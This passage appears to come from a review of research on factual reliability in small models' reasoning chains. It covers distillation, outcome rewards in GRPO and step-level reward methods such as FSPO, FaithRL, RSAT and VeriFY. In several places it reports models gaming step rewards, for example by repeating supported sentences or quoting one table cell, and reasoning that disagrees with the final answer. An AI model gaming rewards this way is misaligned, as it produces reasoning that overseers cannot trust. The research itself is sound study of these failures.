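The second row covers 784 questions for which both audited chains ended in the right answer. Discarding chains with wrong answers, as developers often do before reusing the rest for training, would therefore not remove the problem. For the style check, Kimi-K2.6 rewrote the original student's steps as flowing prose and the distilled student's as a numbered outline. The gap stayed about as large, so the judge wasn't just reacting to the teacher's writing style.

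The other two language models provide weaker evidence than the table suggests. They marked more than half of the steps as uncertain, and if all of those steps were correct, the increases would shrink to 1.6 points for GLM and 0.25 for Hunyuan. Kimi-K2.6 marked only 9% of steps as uncertain, and its increase stays at about 18 points whether those steps count as correct or false.

The clinician graded 150 steps without knowing which model had written them. If the steps were split evenly among the original student, the distilled student and the teacher, the 13-point increase would have a margin of error of about 18 points. The clinician's ranking agrees with the judges', but these grades alone could not have established the increase.

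The judges' estimates of the original student's error rate range from 9.7% to 30.6%, so the evidence for an increase is much stronger than the evidence for any particular rate.

A reader would have had trouble noticing that the student's steps were false much more often after distillation. Steps containing words such as "may" or "likely" were about 24 percentage points more likely to be false than other steps, both before and after distillation, but the distilled student used such words only slightly more often.

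### How votes improve while claims get worse

A majority vote can change when a few chains switch answers. Suppose 34 of the 64 chains choose a wrong option, 26 choose the right one and 4 choose something else. If eight chains move from the wrong option to the right one, the right one wins 34 to 26. The model now gets full credit for the question, even if the steps in its chains are no more accurate than before.

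Most of the gain came from questions where the right option had been the second most common answer before distillation. There were 196 of these, and the right option won the vote on 123 of them afterwards. Another 36 questions changed from wrong to right, and 40 changed from right to wrong. Across all the questions, the share of chains with the right answer rose only from 71.4% to 76.2%, about half as much as the accuracy of the vote.

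A medical reasoning chain contains many claims that the final choice doesn't test. A student model can choose the correct option even if it rejects a wrong diagnosis for a false reason, exaggerates how strongly a symptom points to a disease, or misdescribes an option it would have rejected anyway.

The student's claims probably got worse because it learned to make the kinds of claims an expert makes without having the knowledge to get them right, which the training loss does nothing to prevent. The teacher's own mistakes don't explain the change. When Jiang and colleagues trained another copy of the student on chains from Qwen3 14B, its error rate rose to 41.1%. Yet on a sample of 500 questions, Qwen3 14B's own steps were false 31.5% of the time, almost the same as the original student's 31.0%. Training on the much cleaner chains from DeepSeek-V3.2 raised the student's error rate even more.

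The student may also choose an answer first and then invent reasons for it. To test this, the researchers cut its reasoning chains short and measured the probability of its eventual answer. Before any reasoning, that probability averaged 0.75 in the original student and 0.64 in the distilled one. The distilled student also settled on its answer slightly later. It therefore seems to decide more during the chain than the original student does, even though its chain contains more false claims.

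### Larger students and other subjects

Jiang and colleagues ran the same procedure on four other students, using 500 of the MedQA questions and one chain per question.

| Student | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | False steps before (%) | False steps after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 71.6 | 76.6 | 31.0 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74.6 | 80.8 | 31.5 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.8 | 84.2 | 22.8 | 30.6 |
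| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.8 | 73.6 | 31.2 | 45.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.6 | 67.6 | 56.5 | 49.1 |

The increase was much larger in the two 8-billion-parameter students than in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter ones, but it was no smaller at 32 billion than at 14 billion. The distilled 32-billion-parameter model wrote false steps about as often as the 8-billion-parameter model did before distillation.

Mistral 7B, by contrast, started with much lower accuracy and more false steps, and improved on both after distillation. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this weaker student gained knowledge it needed from the chains. The improvement in its steps is less certain than it looks, though, because the judge marked 14.9% of them as uncertain after distillation and almost none before. If those steps were all false, the error rate would have stayed at about 57%.

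The pattern was also weaker outside medicine. On ARC-Challenge, the harder of the school science sets, Qwen3 8B's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.6% and its rate of false steps barely changed, from 9.2% to 8.6%. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, accuracy stayed at about 92.5% while the rate of false steps rose from 6.7% to 11.3%.

From these results, Jiang and colleagues infer that steps get worse when two conditions hold. First, the final answer is short and leaves most of the reasoning unchecked, as a diagnosis does. Second, the student can imitate an expert's explanation but doesn't know enough to get each claim right. ARC doesn't meet the first condition because its explanations are short and closely tied to the answer, and Mistral doesn't meet the second.

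The GSM8K result doesn't fit this account so easily. Jiang and colleagues treat it as a limit of the effect, partly because the teacher's steps were false more often (8.8%) than the original student's (6.7%). But the student's rise to 11.3% after distillation is statistically significant and, in relative terms, about as large as the rise on MedQA. In mathematics, a wrong intermediate number usually makes the answer wrong, so one would expect the need for a correct answer to limit false steps. Distillation may make steps less reliable in mathematics too, though the rate of false steps starts much lower.

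The two conditions are a reasonable summary, but the researchers arrived at them after seeing the results, and the cases differ in several ways. The audit included no student model below 7 billion parameters. A student with 1 or 2 billion parameters might improve as Mistral did, because it has more to learn, or get worse, because it has less of the knowledge the chains depend on.

### Can false steps teach right answers?

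In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) deliberately trained student models on false steps to test whether students need true steps to learn right answers. If they did, better answers would be a sign of better steps.

The experiments used Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B as students on three sets of questions, each with a supplied text. The students learned to write two short steps that a program could check, instead of a free-form chain of thought. The first named the type of question and the second quoted the relevant fact. One version of the training data had correct steps, while the other had the wrong type and the wrong fact but still gave the correct answer.

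One question lists Morus Hasratyan's jobs and asks where else he worked while he was at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. The answer is the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975. After training on false steps, the Llama student quoted his 1959 job at a Royal Air Force college, then gave the correct answer, the museum.

Bhambri and colleagues report that correct steps led to correct answers on only 28% of the test problems, and that training on false steps did not consistently lower accuracy. The 28% figure doesn't show that correct steps are useless, because that depends on how often the student model would have been right without them. The results for false steps are more informative, because a student that quotes the wrong job but names the right employer must have found the employer another way, probably from the supplied text.

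The job-history questions made it easy to ignore the steps, since Qwen3 1.7B got 60% of them right after training on answers alone. A student couldn't ignore the steps in the same way on a task where it has to write down intermediate results, such as a long chain of box swaps. The experiment shows that training can separate answers from steps when the student can reach the answer without them, as the capacity argument's fifth premise predicts.

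Bhambri and colleagues also found that student models learned most from DeepSeek-R1's long chains, although people rated these the least interpretable of four kinds. The long chains scored an average of 4.59 out of 5 for the mental effort required to follow them.

### Facts recalled after reasoning training

The students in those two experiments were trained and tested on similar questions, but general reasoning models usually learn from mathematics and code, and people then ask them about other subjects. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) compared four 1.5 to 14 billion parameter students distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to the ordinary instruction-trained versions of similar models. The distilled students hallucinated much more on all three tests. The table shows the percentage of truthful or correct answers for two of the pairs.

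| Test | Qwen2.5 7B | R1-distilled Qwen 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | R1-distilled Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 36.7 | 6.9 | 26.4 | 8.8 |
| HaluEval-QA | 38.4 | 11.6 | 36.7 | 14.6 |
| HalluQA | 32.0 | 3.1 | 12.2 | 4.6 |

Some of these scores are too low to measure knowledge. In HaluEval-QA, the model chooses which of two answers is correct, so guessing would score 50%. To choose the wrong answer 88.4% of the time, a model would usually have to recognize the right one. Many of the distilled students' responses may have been marked wrong because they didn't follow the required answer format or never reached an answer. The drop might still include real factual errors, but the scores can't show how many.

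In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) give more believable scores and compare three training routes. They asked released models factual questions from TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA, without any source text. These are the results for the models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

| Model | Reasoning training | SimpleQA before → after (%) | TriviaQA before → after (%) |
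|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | Supervised only | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Reinforcement only | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| DeepMath-Zero 7B | Reinforcement only | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| GLM-4-Z1-9B | Supervised, then reinforcement | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |

All four models that had gone through both stages, including three with 32 billion parameters or more, improved on both tests. Yao and colleagues conclude that using both stages tends to reduce hallucination, while using either one alone tends to increase it.

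The evidence for small models is thin, because only one of the four is small and it gained just 1 and 2.4 points. The models also came from different companies that trained them on different data, as the researchers acknowledge. The researchers didn't have the version of GLM-4-Z1-9B that its developers started from, so they compared it with another chat model. In the supervised-only group, the effect of training may depend on model size. Distillation from R1 lowered TriviaQA accuracy by 16 points at 8 billion parameters, 5.7 at 14 billion and 1.1 at 32 billion, and raised it by 1.1 at 70 billion. There was no such trend on SimpleQA.

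A model can also score lower without stating a falsehood. Some of the reasoning models repeated the same thought until they ran out of space and never answered. Yao and colleagues found such repetition in 14.7% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers on TriviaQA. Those cases made up just under 10% of all questions, so repetition could account for at most half of the model's 20-point drop.

They also argue that single-stage training destroys a model's internal information about whether its answer will be correct. Their evidence comes from a probe that predicts correctness. But nine of the ten published probe scores are identical to the same models' TriviaQA scores, which looks like a copying error, so the claim needs a new test.

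Calibration depends on what the training covers. DeepMath-Zero and two supervised-only models with 14 billion parameters became less well calibrated on TriviaQA, while Jiang and colleagues' student model became better calibrated on the kind of medical question it had trained on.

The complete pipeline can improve a model's accuracy on short questions but make its long answers less accurate. Yao and colleagues found DeepSeek-R1 more accurate on short questions than DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning model from the same family. But *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that web search results supported an average of 44.7% of the claims in R1's long answers, compared with 55.0% for V3.

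### What an outcome reward does to a false step

Outcome rewards may explain why reinforcement learning can leave false steps in place. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same question. The method scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes all tokens in attempts with positive scores more likely, including those in false steps, and all tokens in attempts with negative scores less likely.

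Suppose that two of eight attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. Every step gets the score of the attempt it appears in, so the false step "15% is 0.2" gets +1.73 in a correct attempt, and the true step "15% is 0.15" gets −0.58 in a wrong one.

These accidents partly cancel over many attempts. What matters on average is

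P(correct answer | the chain contains the step) − P(correct answer).

A false step that doesn't affect the answer has a value of zero, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages it. A false step that leads to wrong answers has a negative value, and training makes it less common. But some false steps lead to correct answers, and training makes these more common. Suppose a model answers 50% of its medical questions correctly overall, but 70% when it gives a certain false reason for rejecting a tempting wrong option. The value of that false reason is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so the model learns to give it more often.

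Li and Ng offer a different explanation, in three theorems about rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first concerns how noisy the training signal is. If a model answers correctly with probability *p*, the signal from one attempt is some vector *v* with probability *p* and zero otherwise, so its average is *pv* and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*)|*v*|². This variance shrinks from 0.25|*v*|² at *p* = 0.5 to about 0.01|*v*|² at *p* = 0.01, but Li and Ng state that it is extremely high when *p* is small.

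The quantity that grows is the variance relative to the square of the average:

*p*(1 − *p*)|*v*|² ÷ *p*²|*v*|² = (1 − *p*)/*p*.

This is 1 at *p* = 0.5 and 99 at *p* = 0.01. Li and Ng note in their proof that the variance is high relative to the mean, so the idea is sound even though their theorem states it wrongly. High relative variance matters for small models because they succeed less often on hard problems. At *p* = 0.01, all eight attempts fail 92% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from the question. A weak, noisy signal explains slow or unstable learning, but not why a model would invent more facts.

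According to the second theorem, maximising the reward forces a model to keep its outputs varied, which raises the risk of hallucination. But a model that always gives the same correct answer earns the maximum reward with no variety. The proof assumes the need for exploration instead of deriving it. The third theorem is correct and more useful. A model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so it gets no signal to change. This shows that outcome rewards can fail to correct a confident error, but not that they create one.

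None of the theorems can explain Li and Ng's results for the distilled students, which learned by supervised fine-tuning and received no reinforcement learning of their own. The theorems are also about whole answers, not the steps within them.

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to make a small model less factual, and the result may depend on what the reward measures. Chen and colleagues rewarded Llama 3.1 8B for the share of supported claims in its long answers and for the answers' overall quality. Supervised training first raised the share of supported claims from 45.0% to 55.9%, and reinforcement learning with this reward then raised it to 68.1%. Li and Ng's own remedy, FSPO, rewards individual steps.

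### Whether reasoning and answer still agree

Reinforcement learning may also weaken the connection between a model's steps and its answer. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) measured this on 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code and law. They first let a model answer normally, then placed a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of its reasoning and had it continue.

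A model passes on a problem if it meets three requirements:

1. In the normal response, the reasoning and the answer agree, or the model explains why it changed its mind.
2. The same is true of the response that starts with the flawed argument.
3. The flawed argument changes the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its final answer.

The score is the percentage of problems the model passes, counting only problems where the flawed argument contradicts the model's original reasoning. It combines reliance with internal consistency. The table compares versions of two models at different stages of training.

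| Version | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.3 | 65.9 |
| Supervised only | 60.1 | 61.4 |
| Reinforcement only | 58.7 | – |
| Supervised, then reinforcement | 46.3 | 50.9 |

Adding reinforcement learning after supervised training lowered the score by 14 points in one family and 10 in the other. About the same share of problems counted toward the score before and after, so the selection of problems probably doesn't explain the drop. Han and colleagues attribute it to rewards that depend on the final answer and the format but not on whether the two parts of a response agree. When they separately applied a reward for writing in clear steps to responses from models distilled from R1, self-contradictory responses earned slightly more on average than consistent ones.

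A lower score doesn't always indicate a fault. If the flawed argument contains an arithmetic error, a model that explains the error and returns to its original answer fails the third requirement because its conclusion hasn't changed, while a model that corrects the error without mentioning it fails the second. Reinforcement learning probably makes models better at finding and correcting such errors, so part of the drop could reflect greater skill. The fully trained MiMo-7B scored only 7% on mathematics, where errors are easiest to catch. But Han and colleagues found that most failures across all the models came from unexplained changes of position, which are a real problem for anyone who reads the reasoning.

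These results are compatible with Yao and colleagues' finding that the complete pipeline helps, because Yao and colleagues counted correct facts in final answers, while Han and colleagues tested how consistent reasoning and answers remained after an edit. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, which appears in both studies, scored 30 points lower than its base model on TriviaQA but less than one point lower on consistency. The kind of edit also matters, since Xin found that further training barely changed how much Qwen3 models of 4 billion parameters or more relied on written box arrangements.

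## Training small models to write reliable steps

An outcome reward gives every step in an attempt the same credit, whether the step is true or false. Since 2025, several research groups have added rewards for individual steps, and others have trained small models to decline questions they would probably get wrong. Unlike Mix Distillation, which changes only which chains a student imitates, these methods check what the student itself writes.

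### Equal credit for true and false steps

Most of the methods build on GRPO, which is short for group-relative policy optimisation. Suppose a contract names Arden as the supplier and Birch as the carrier, and requires payment within 60 days. A model has to name the supplier and makes four attempts:

| Attempt | First step | Second step | Answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payment is due in 60 days (true) | Arden supplies the goods (true) | Arden | 1 |
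| 2 | Payment is due in 30 days (false) | Arden supplies the goods (true) | Arden | 1 |
| 3 | Payment is due in 60 days (true) | Birch supplies the goods (false) | Birch | 0 |
| 4 | Payment is due in 30 days (false) | Birch supplies the goods (false) | Birch | 0 |

The group's mean reward and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the attempts' scores, called advantages (*A*), are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Every token gets its attempt's advantage. The false "30 days" in attempt 2 therefore gets +1, the same as the true "60 days" in attempt 1, while the true "60 days" in attempt 3 gets −1. Across the group, the advantages for each version of the payment term sum to zero, so training doesn't favor the true one.

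GRPO then adjusts the model's parameters to increase the average, over all tokens, of

min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 0.8, 1.2) × *A*),

where *ρ* is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps that ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. Making a credited token more than 20% likelier, or a penalised one more than 20% less likely, brings no further gain, which limits how far one update moves the model. An older method, PPO, estimates the baseline with a second network that is usually as large as the model. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it needs much less memory.

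### Changing the credit of a single step

Li and Ng designed FSPO (factuality-aware step-wise policy optimisation) to give true and false steps different credit. An automatic checker compares each sentence of the chain with supplied evidence and scores it +1 if the evidence supports it, 0 if the evidence is neutral and −1 if the evidence contradicts it. An attempt's reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, plus the average score of its sentences. The four attempts above would get rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

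FSPO then reverses the sign of the advantage for any sentence whose score has the opposite sign. In attempt 2, the advantage is positive but "30 days" is false, so that sentence's tokens get −0.45. In attempt 3, the true "60 days" gets +0.45 even though the answer is wrong. Neutral sentences, such as "Wait, let me check", keep the advantage of the whole attempt.

Li and Ng trained three models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on 2,000 questions with Wikipedia evidence and about 8,500 mathematics problems. For the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, and accuracy on HaluEval-QA rose from 48.0% to 83.0%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same scores rose from 26.4% to 41.1% and from 36.7% to 67.1%. Performance on mathematics also improved, but these problems had no evidence to check steps against, and Li and Ng used ordinary GRPO on them.

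Comparing a model before and after training overstates what the step reward contributes. Llama initially scored below chance on HaluEval-QA, so part of its gain may come from learning the answer format. It is fairer to compare FSPO with other ways of training the same model on the same data. Qwen2.5 7B was also trained with plain GRPO, and with a version that added the step scores to the reward but never reversed any signs. FSPO did better than both on HaluEval-QA and on a set of competition mathematics problems, so the reversal seems to help.

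These tests grade final answers. Li and Ng also report that FSPO's steps had higher factuality scores than GRPO's at about the same response length. However, the reward came from HHEM, Vectara's checking model, and Li and Ng name no other judge for the factuality scores.

### Restarting from the last supported sentence

Nie and colleagues, who found unsupported sentences in most of the chains they checked from two small reasoning models, designed FaithRL for models under 2 billion parameters. It works as follows:

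1. The model writes eight attempts at a question about a supplied text, and HHEM checks every sentence of each chain against the text.
2. At the first unsupported sentence, the program cuts the chain and has the model continue afresh from the sentences before the cut.
3. The original attempt and its new version both go into the group. If HHEM finds no unsupported sentence, the program adds a new attempt from scratch instead, so the group always has 16 attempts.
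4. If the answer is wrong, every token gets a reward of −1. If it is right, each supported sentence gets +1 and each unsupported one −1.

The restart in the second step is also a way of rewarding individual reasoning steps. If the original attempt ends in a wrong answer and the new version in a right one, the sentences they share appear in both a failed and a successful attempt, so the difference in credit falls mainly on the text after the restart point.

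To get the final credit, FaithRL subtracts the group's average token reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. The next table compares the three methods on the payment step in the contract example. For FaithRL, the table assumes equal-length steps and leaves out the restarts and the answer tokens.

| Payment step | GRPO | FSPO | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, right answer | +1 | +1.34 | +1.25 |
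| False, right answer | +1 | −0.45 | −0.75 |
| True, wrong answer | −1 | +0.45 | −0.75 |
| False, wrong answer | −1 | −1.34 | −0.75 |

Unlike FSPO, FaithRL penalises a true step in an attempt that ends in a wrong answer. It could therefore penalise a model for reading the text correctly when the model's mistake was elsewhere.

Nie and colleagues trained three models on 8,000 questions and tested them on the five datasets from their diagnosis. Each cell gives the average percentage of grounded answers, then the average F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer.

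| Training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 / 44.9 | 81.3 / 60.2 | 90.1 / 69.3 |
| GRPO | 77.3 / 38.7 | 80.0 / 63.7 | 81.8 / 69.9 |
| FSPO | 69.5 / 54.2 | 81.7 / 61.5 | 90.2 / 69.5 |
| FaithRL | 79.8 / 62.3 | 83.5 / 65.1 | 91.5 / 73.7 |

FaithRL has the best scores in every column, but only the DeepSeek model, which started lowest, improved greatly in grounding. The two Qwen3 models gained only one or two points. Strangely, GRPO lowered the DeepSeek model's F1 by 6 points even though it rewards right answers. Nie and colleagues don't explain this, and a poorly tuned baseline would make FaithRL look better than it is, so the comparison with no training is safer.

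The steps improved more than the answers did. On NewsQA, the share of unsupported sentences in the DeepSeek model's chains fell from 21.0% to 7.5% when the answer was right and from 40.6% to 13.9% when it was wrong. For Qwen3-1.7B, the share fell from 8.3% to 5.4% for right answers and from 19.7% to 11.5% for wrong ones. Sentences on the key path to the answer improved about as much. Qwen3-32B judged the sentences, while HHEM supplied the training rewards, so the improvement wasn't simply a result of training against the same judge.

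FaithRL also helped with the misleading questions that GPT-5.2 wrote from the models' own unsupported steps. The DeepSeek model's share of grounded answers on these questions rose from 40.5% to 65.5% with FaithRL, compared with 52.9% with GRPO. Its accuracy on the GSM8K math benchmark also rose, from 75.6% to 85.8%, even though FaithRL trained it on text questions.

### What produced the gains

Nie and colleagues retrained the DeepSeek model several times, removing one part of FaithRL each time. Without the restarts, grounding fell from 79.8% to 67.2% and F1 from 62.3 to 54.3. That grounding score is only one point above the untrained model's, so explicit sentence rewards alone barely improved the grounding of answers. They report no version with restarts and a plain outcome reward, so it is unclear whether the sentence rewards add anything to the restarts.

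Restarts often fail to remove unsupported material. In the DeepSeek model, 61% of the restarted attempts contained it, compared with 88% of the originals. Even so, the restarted attempt earned a higher reward than its original 83% of the time. GRPO only compares attempts with each other, so a somewhat better continuation is enough to produce a useful training signal.

The quality of the checker matters even more, because a step reward from a worse checker can evidently do more harm than no step reward. When Nie and colleagues replaced HHEM with Qwen3-8B as the checker, training lowered Qwen3-1.7B's grounding from 90.1% to 83.4% and Qwen3-0.6B's from 81.3% to 76.1%. Against human labels for 200 responses, HHEM had a recall of 83% and a precision of 86%. If those figures refer to unsupported sentences, HHEM missed about one in six of them, and about one in seven of the sentences it flagged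 was supported.

A model can also earn step rewards without reasoning. During training, the DeepSeek model had to determine which director was born earlier, that of *Wild City* or that of *Codine*. It generated dozens of sentences repeating who had directed which film and stating that this "aligns with" the supplied text. The text supported most of these sentences, so they earned credit, but they didn't help the model compare the directors' birth dates.

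FaithRL has two penalties against repetition. The first compares each new sentence with the most similar earlier sentence in the chain. If the similarity is above 0.9, the new sentence loses 0.2 for each near-repeat of that earlier sentence so far, including itself. The first near-repeat earns 0.8 instead of 1, the second 0.6, and the fifth nothing. The second penalty applies to repeated sequences of words. Removing the first penalty lowered grounding by 1.9 points and F1 by 1.2, and removing the second lowered them by 5.7 and 7.6.

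Both penalties compare a model's sentences only with each other, so neither stops it from copying the supplied text one sentence at a time. Wholesale copying seems unlikely here, since the DeepSeek model averaged only 337 tokens per sample during training, compared with 1,027 under GRPO. But a lower share of unsupported sentences could still come partly from the model writing safer ones.

### Citing the cells of a table

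Grounding is easier to check when each step cites its evidence. In *RSAT*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to answer questions about tables in a fixed format where every step lists the row and column of each cell it depends on.

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on 900 examples written by Claude Opus 4.5. A program checked that every cited cell existed and that each example had three or four steps, but it did not check whether the cells supported the steps. The students learned the format, with about 99% of their outputs following it, but their average grounding score was only 0.22 out of 1.

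The second stage used GRPO on 500 questions, with eight attempts at each and this reward:

answer F1 + 0.3 × citation validity + 0.5 × grounding + 0.2 × parsimony.

Citation validity is the share of cited cells that exist. Grounding is the probability that the values in the cited cells support a step, as estimated by a small entailment model and averaged over the steps. Parsimony gives full marks for up to three cells per step and none for eight or more, which discourages citing the whole table. An output in the wrong format loses a point.

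| Model | Grounding, first stage | Grounding, both stages | F1, first stage | F1, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

Grounding rose with model size in both families, and the gap between the families almost disappeared at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Grounding differed little by size at the end of the first training stage, so size mostly affected how much a model gained from the reward.

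Without the grounding part of the reward, grounding fell to 0.12 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.03 in Llama 3.1 8B, while F1 hardly changed. The models still cited real cells, but most had little to do with their steps. Without the parsimony part, they cited five or six cells per step instead of one or two.

The same entailment model supplied the reward and the final scores, and no person checked its judgements. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy acknowledge this, but argue that the collapse without the grounding reward and the gains in F1 partly answer the concern. Neither point is convincing. The same collapse would occur if the reward had only taught the model to score well with the entailment model. Qwen2.5 7B's F1 was also slightly higher without the grounding reward (0.635 against 0.619), so the gain in F1 can't be a sign of better grounding.

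A model can also score well with little reasoning. The entailment model receives only cell values, so a step that repeats one cell is much safer than a step that counts rows or subtracts one number from another. During training, the outputs shrank from about 250 tokens to between 71 and 211, and some models ended up writing only one step per answer. A score of 0.98 may therefore mean that the model reliably quotes a relevant cell, which helps someone check the answer but is not evidence that the chain of reasoning is sound.

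Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy also had untrained models answer first and add citations afterwards. Because only 13% of these outputs had the right format, they conclude that small models can't cite after the fact. But the models had not learned the format, and most also failed to follow it when citing as they went. Fine-tuning a model on the format before asking it to add citations would be a better test.

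### Limiting departures from the teacher

Mathematics problems often come with no text to check a step against. *The Weakest Link* (Zimmer, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses the teacher model as the check instead. The student writes its own solutions, and the teacher computes the probability of each token. In one example from the paper, a student trained using GRPO with only an outcome reward incorrectly calculated 4.7619, then rounded it to the correct answer, 5.

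Earlier methods subtract a penalty for departing from the teacher, averaged over the solution. A student can then make up for one very improbable step with many predictable sentences. Zimmer and colleagues instead set a limit *d* that the average must respect at every point in the solution. If *μₜ* is the teacher's probability for token *t*, then for every length *T*,

−(1/*T*) × (log *μ*₁ + … + log *μ_T*) ≤ *d*.

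The best setting was *d* = log 4 (about 1.39), so the geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities must never fall below 25%. A solution that breaks this limit gets a reward of −20, while a correct answer gets 1. The teacher is needed only during training.

Although later text can't offset an early departure under this limit, earlier text can still offset a late one. Suppose the teacher gives each of the first 200 tokens a probability of 90%. Their negative log-probabilities total 21, while the limit at that point is 277. A token with a probability of one in a million adds about 14, so the student could write around 20 of them in a row before breaking the limit. A single wrong digit late in a solution would never break it. Zimmer and colleagues prove that the negative log-probability of a token in position *k* can't exceed *k* × *d*, but this ceiling rises with *k*, so it is loosest late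 in the chain, where Advani found that flawed steps tend to occur.

In the table below, the first number in each cell is the percentage of answers that were correct. The second is the percentage of answers that were correct and for which a 32-billion-parameter judge model found no reasoning errors.

| Training | Qwen2.5 1.5B, MATH | Llama 3.2 3B, MATH | Qwen2.5 1.5B, GSM-Symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
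| Imitating the teacher's solutions | 27.0 / 24.7 | 17.5 / 13.6 | 65.9 / 55.8 |
| GRPO | 34.8 / 27.5 | 18.8 / 12.9 | 76.2 / 64.4 |
| Limited departures | 34.9 / 30.0 | 20.5 / 14.1 | 76.1 / 65.8 |

GSM-Symbolic consists of school mathematics problems with altered names and numbers. The new method gave the most error-free solutions in all three settings, but it beat GRPO by only 1 to 3 points. For Qwen2.5 on MATH, it reduced the share of right answers that had flawed reasoning from 21% to 14%. For Llama, that share stayed at 31%, although the model got more answers right.

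After plain imitation, only 9% of Qwen2.5's right answers on MATH had flawed reasoning, but the model got far fewer answers right, probably on easier problems. Tightening the limit to a geometric mean of 75% also reduced Qwen2.5's right answers, to 28.8%. Zimmer and colleagues suggest that a small student model needs room to find simpler solutions than its teacher's, which fits the mixed results of distillation from large teachers.

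### Learning when not to answer

Better steps can't supply a fact the model doesn't have. The usual way to train abstention is to have a model answer many questions, then fine-tune it to decline the ones it got wrong. Altinisik and colleagues found that this also makes small models decline many questions they could have answered. They developed VeriFY, which trains the model to test its answer first.

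A model asked who wrote *Middlemarch* might first write "Charlotte Brontë". It then writes a check question, such as which novels Brontë wrote, answers it, and returns to the original question. If its second answer is George Eliot, the two answers conflict and the model declines to answer. If the answers agree, it gives that answer.

Altinisik and colleagues built the training examples by having each student model answer the questions in its own words, while a 27-billion-parameter model wrote the check questions and judged whether the answers agreed. Many examples contain a wrong first answer, which ordinary fine-tuning would teach the student to repeat. The researchers therefore kept the wrong answers in the text but excluded them from the loss, so the student learned to respond to mistakes without learning to write them.

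The next table shows how each kind of training changed results on TriviaQA, in percentage points of all questions. The VeriFY figures are for the version that excludes only the wrong answers from the loss.

| Model | Usual training: wrong answers avoided | Usual training: right answers lost | VeriFY: wrong answers avoided | VeriFY: right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 27.6 | 11.9 | 23.3 | 4.1 |
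| Qwen2.5 3B | 34.8 | 22.0 | 26.8 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0 | 9.2 | 9.0 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.7 | 16.0 | 28.7 | 4.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15.1 | 12.7 | 12.3 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.3 | 14.2 | 22.4 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.3 | 9.7 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 16.7 | 14.4 | 14.3 | 4.8 |

With VeriFY, the four smaller models avoided about five to seven wrong answers for every right one they lost. The ratio was lower for the larger model in every family, and Llama 3.1 8B lost about as many right answers as it avoided wrong ones. Small models gain more from abstention because they have more wrong answers to avoid.

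VeriFY loses more correct answers on unfamiliar questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, it made Gemma 2 2B decline about a quarter of the questions the model could otherwise have answered correctly. The method also can't catch an error that the model makes consistently. Altinisik and colleagues discarded training examples in which a wrong answer passed the check, so the model wasn't trained on such cases.

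A student model needs examples based on its own knowledge to learn when to abstain. Training Qwen2.5 3B on Gemma 2 2B's examples taught it nothing useful about abstaining. It was right on 57.8% of the questions it attempted, both before and after the training.

Nie and colleagues describe TruthRL, a 2025 method that puts abstention into the reward instead. It uses GRPO with three reward values, which we can take as +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose a small model gives three wrong answers to a hard question and declines once. An ordinary outcome reward is zero for all four attempts, so the model learns nothing from them. With three values, the mean reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so declining gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58.

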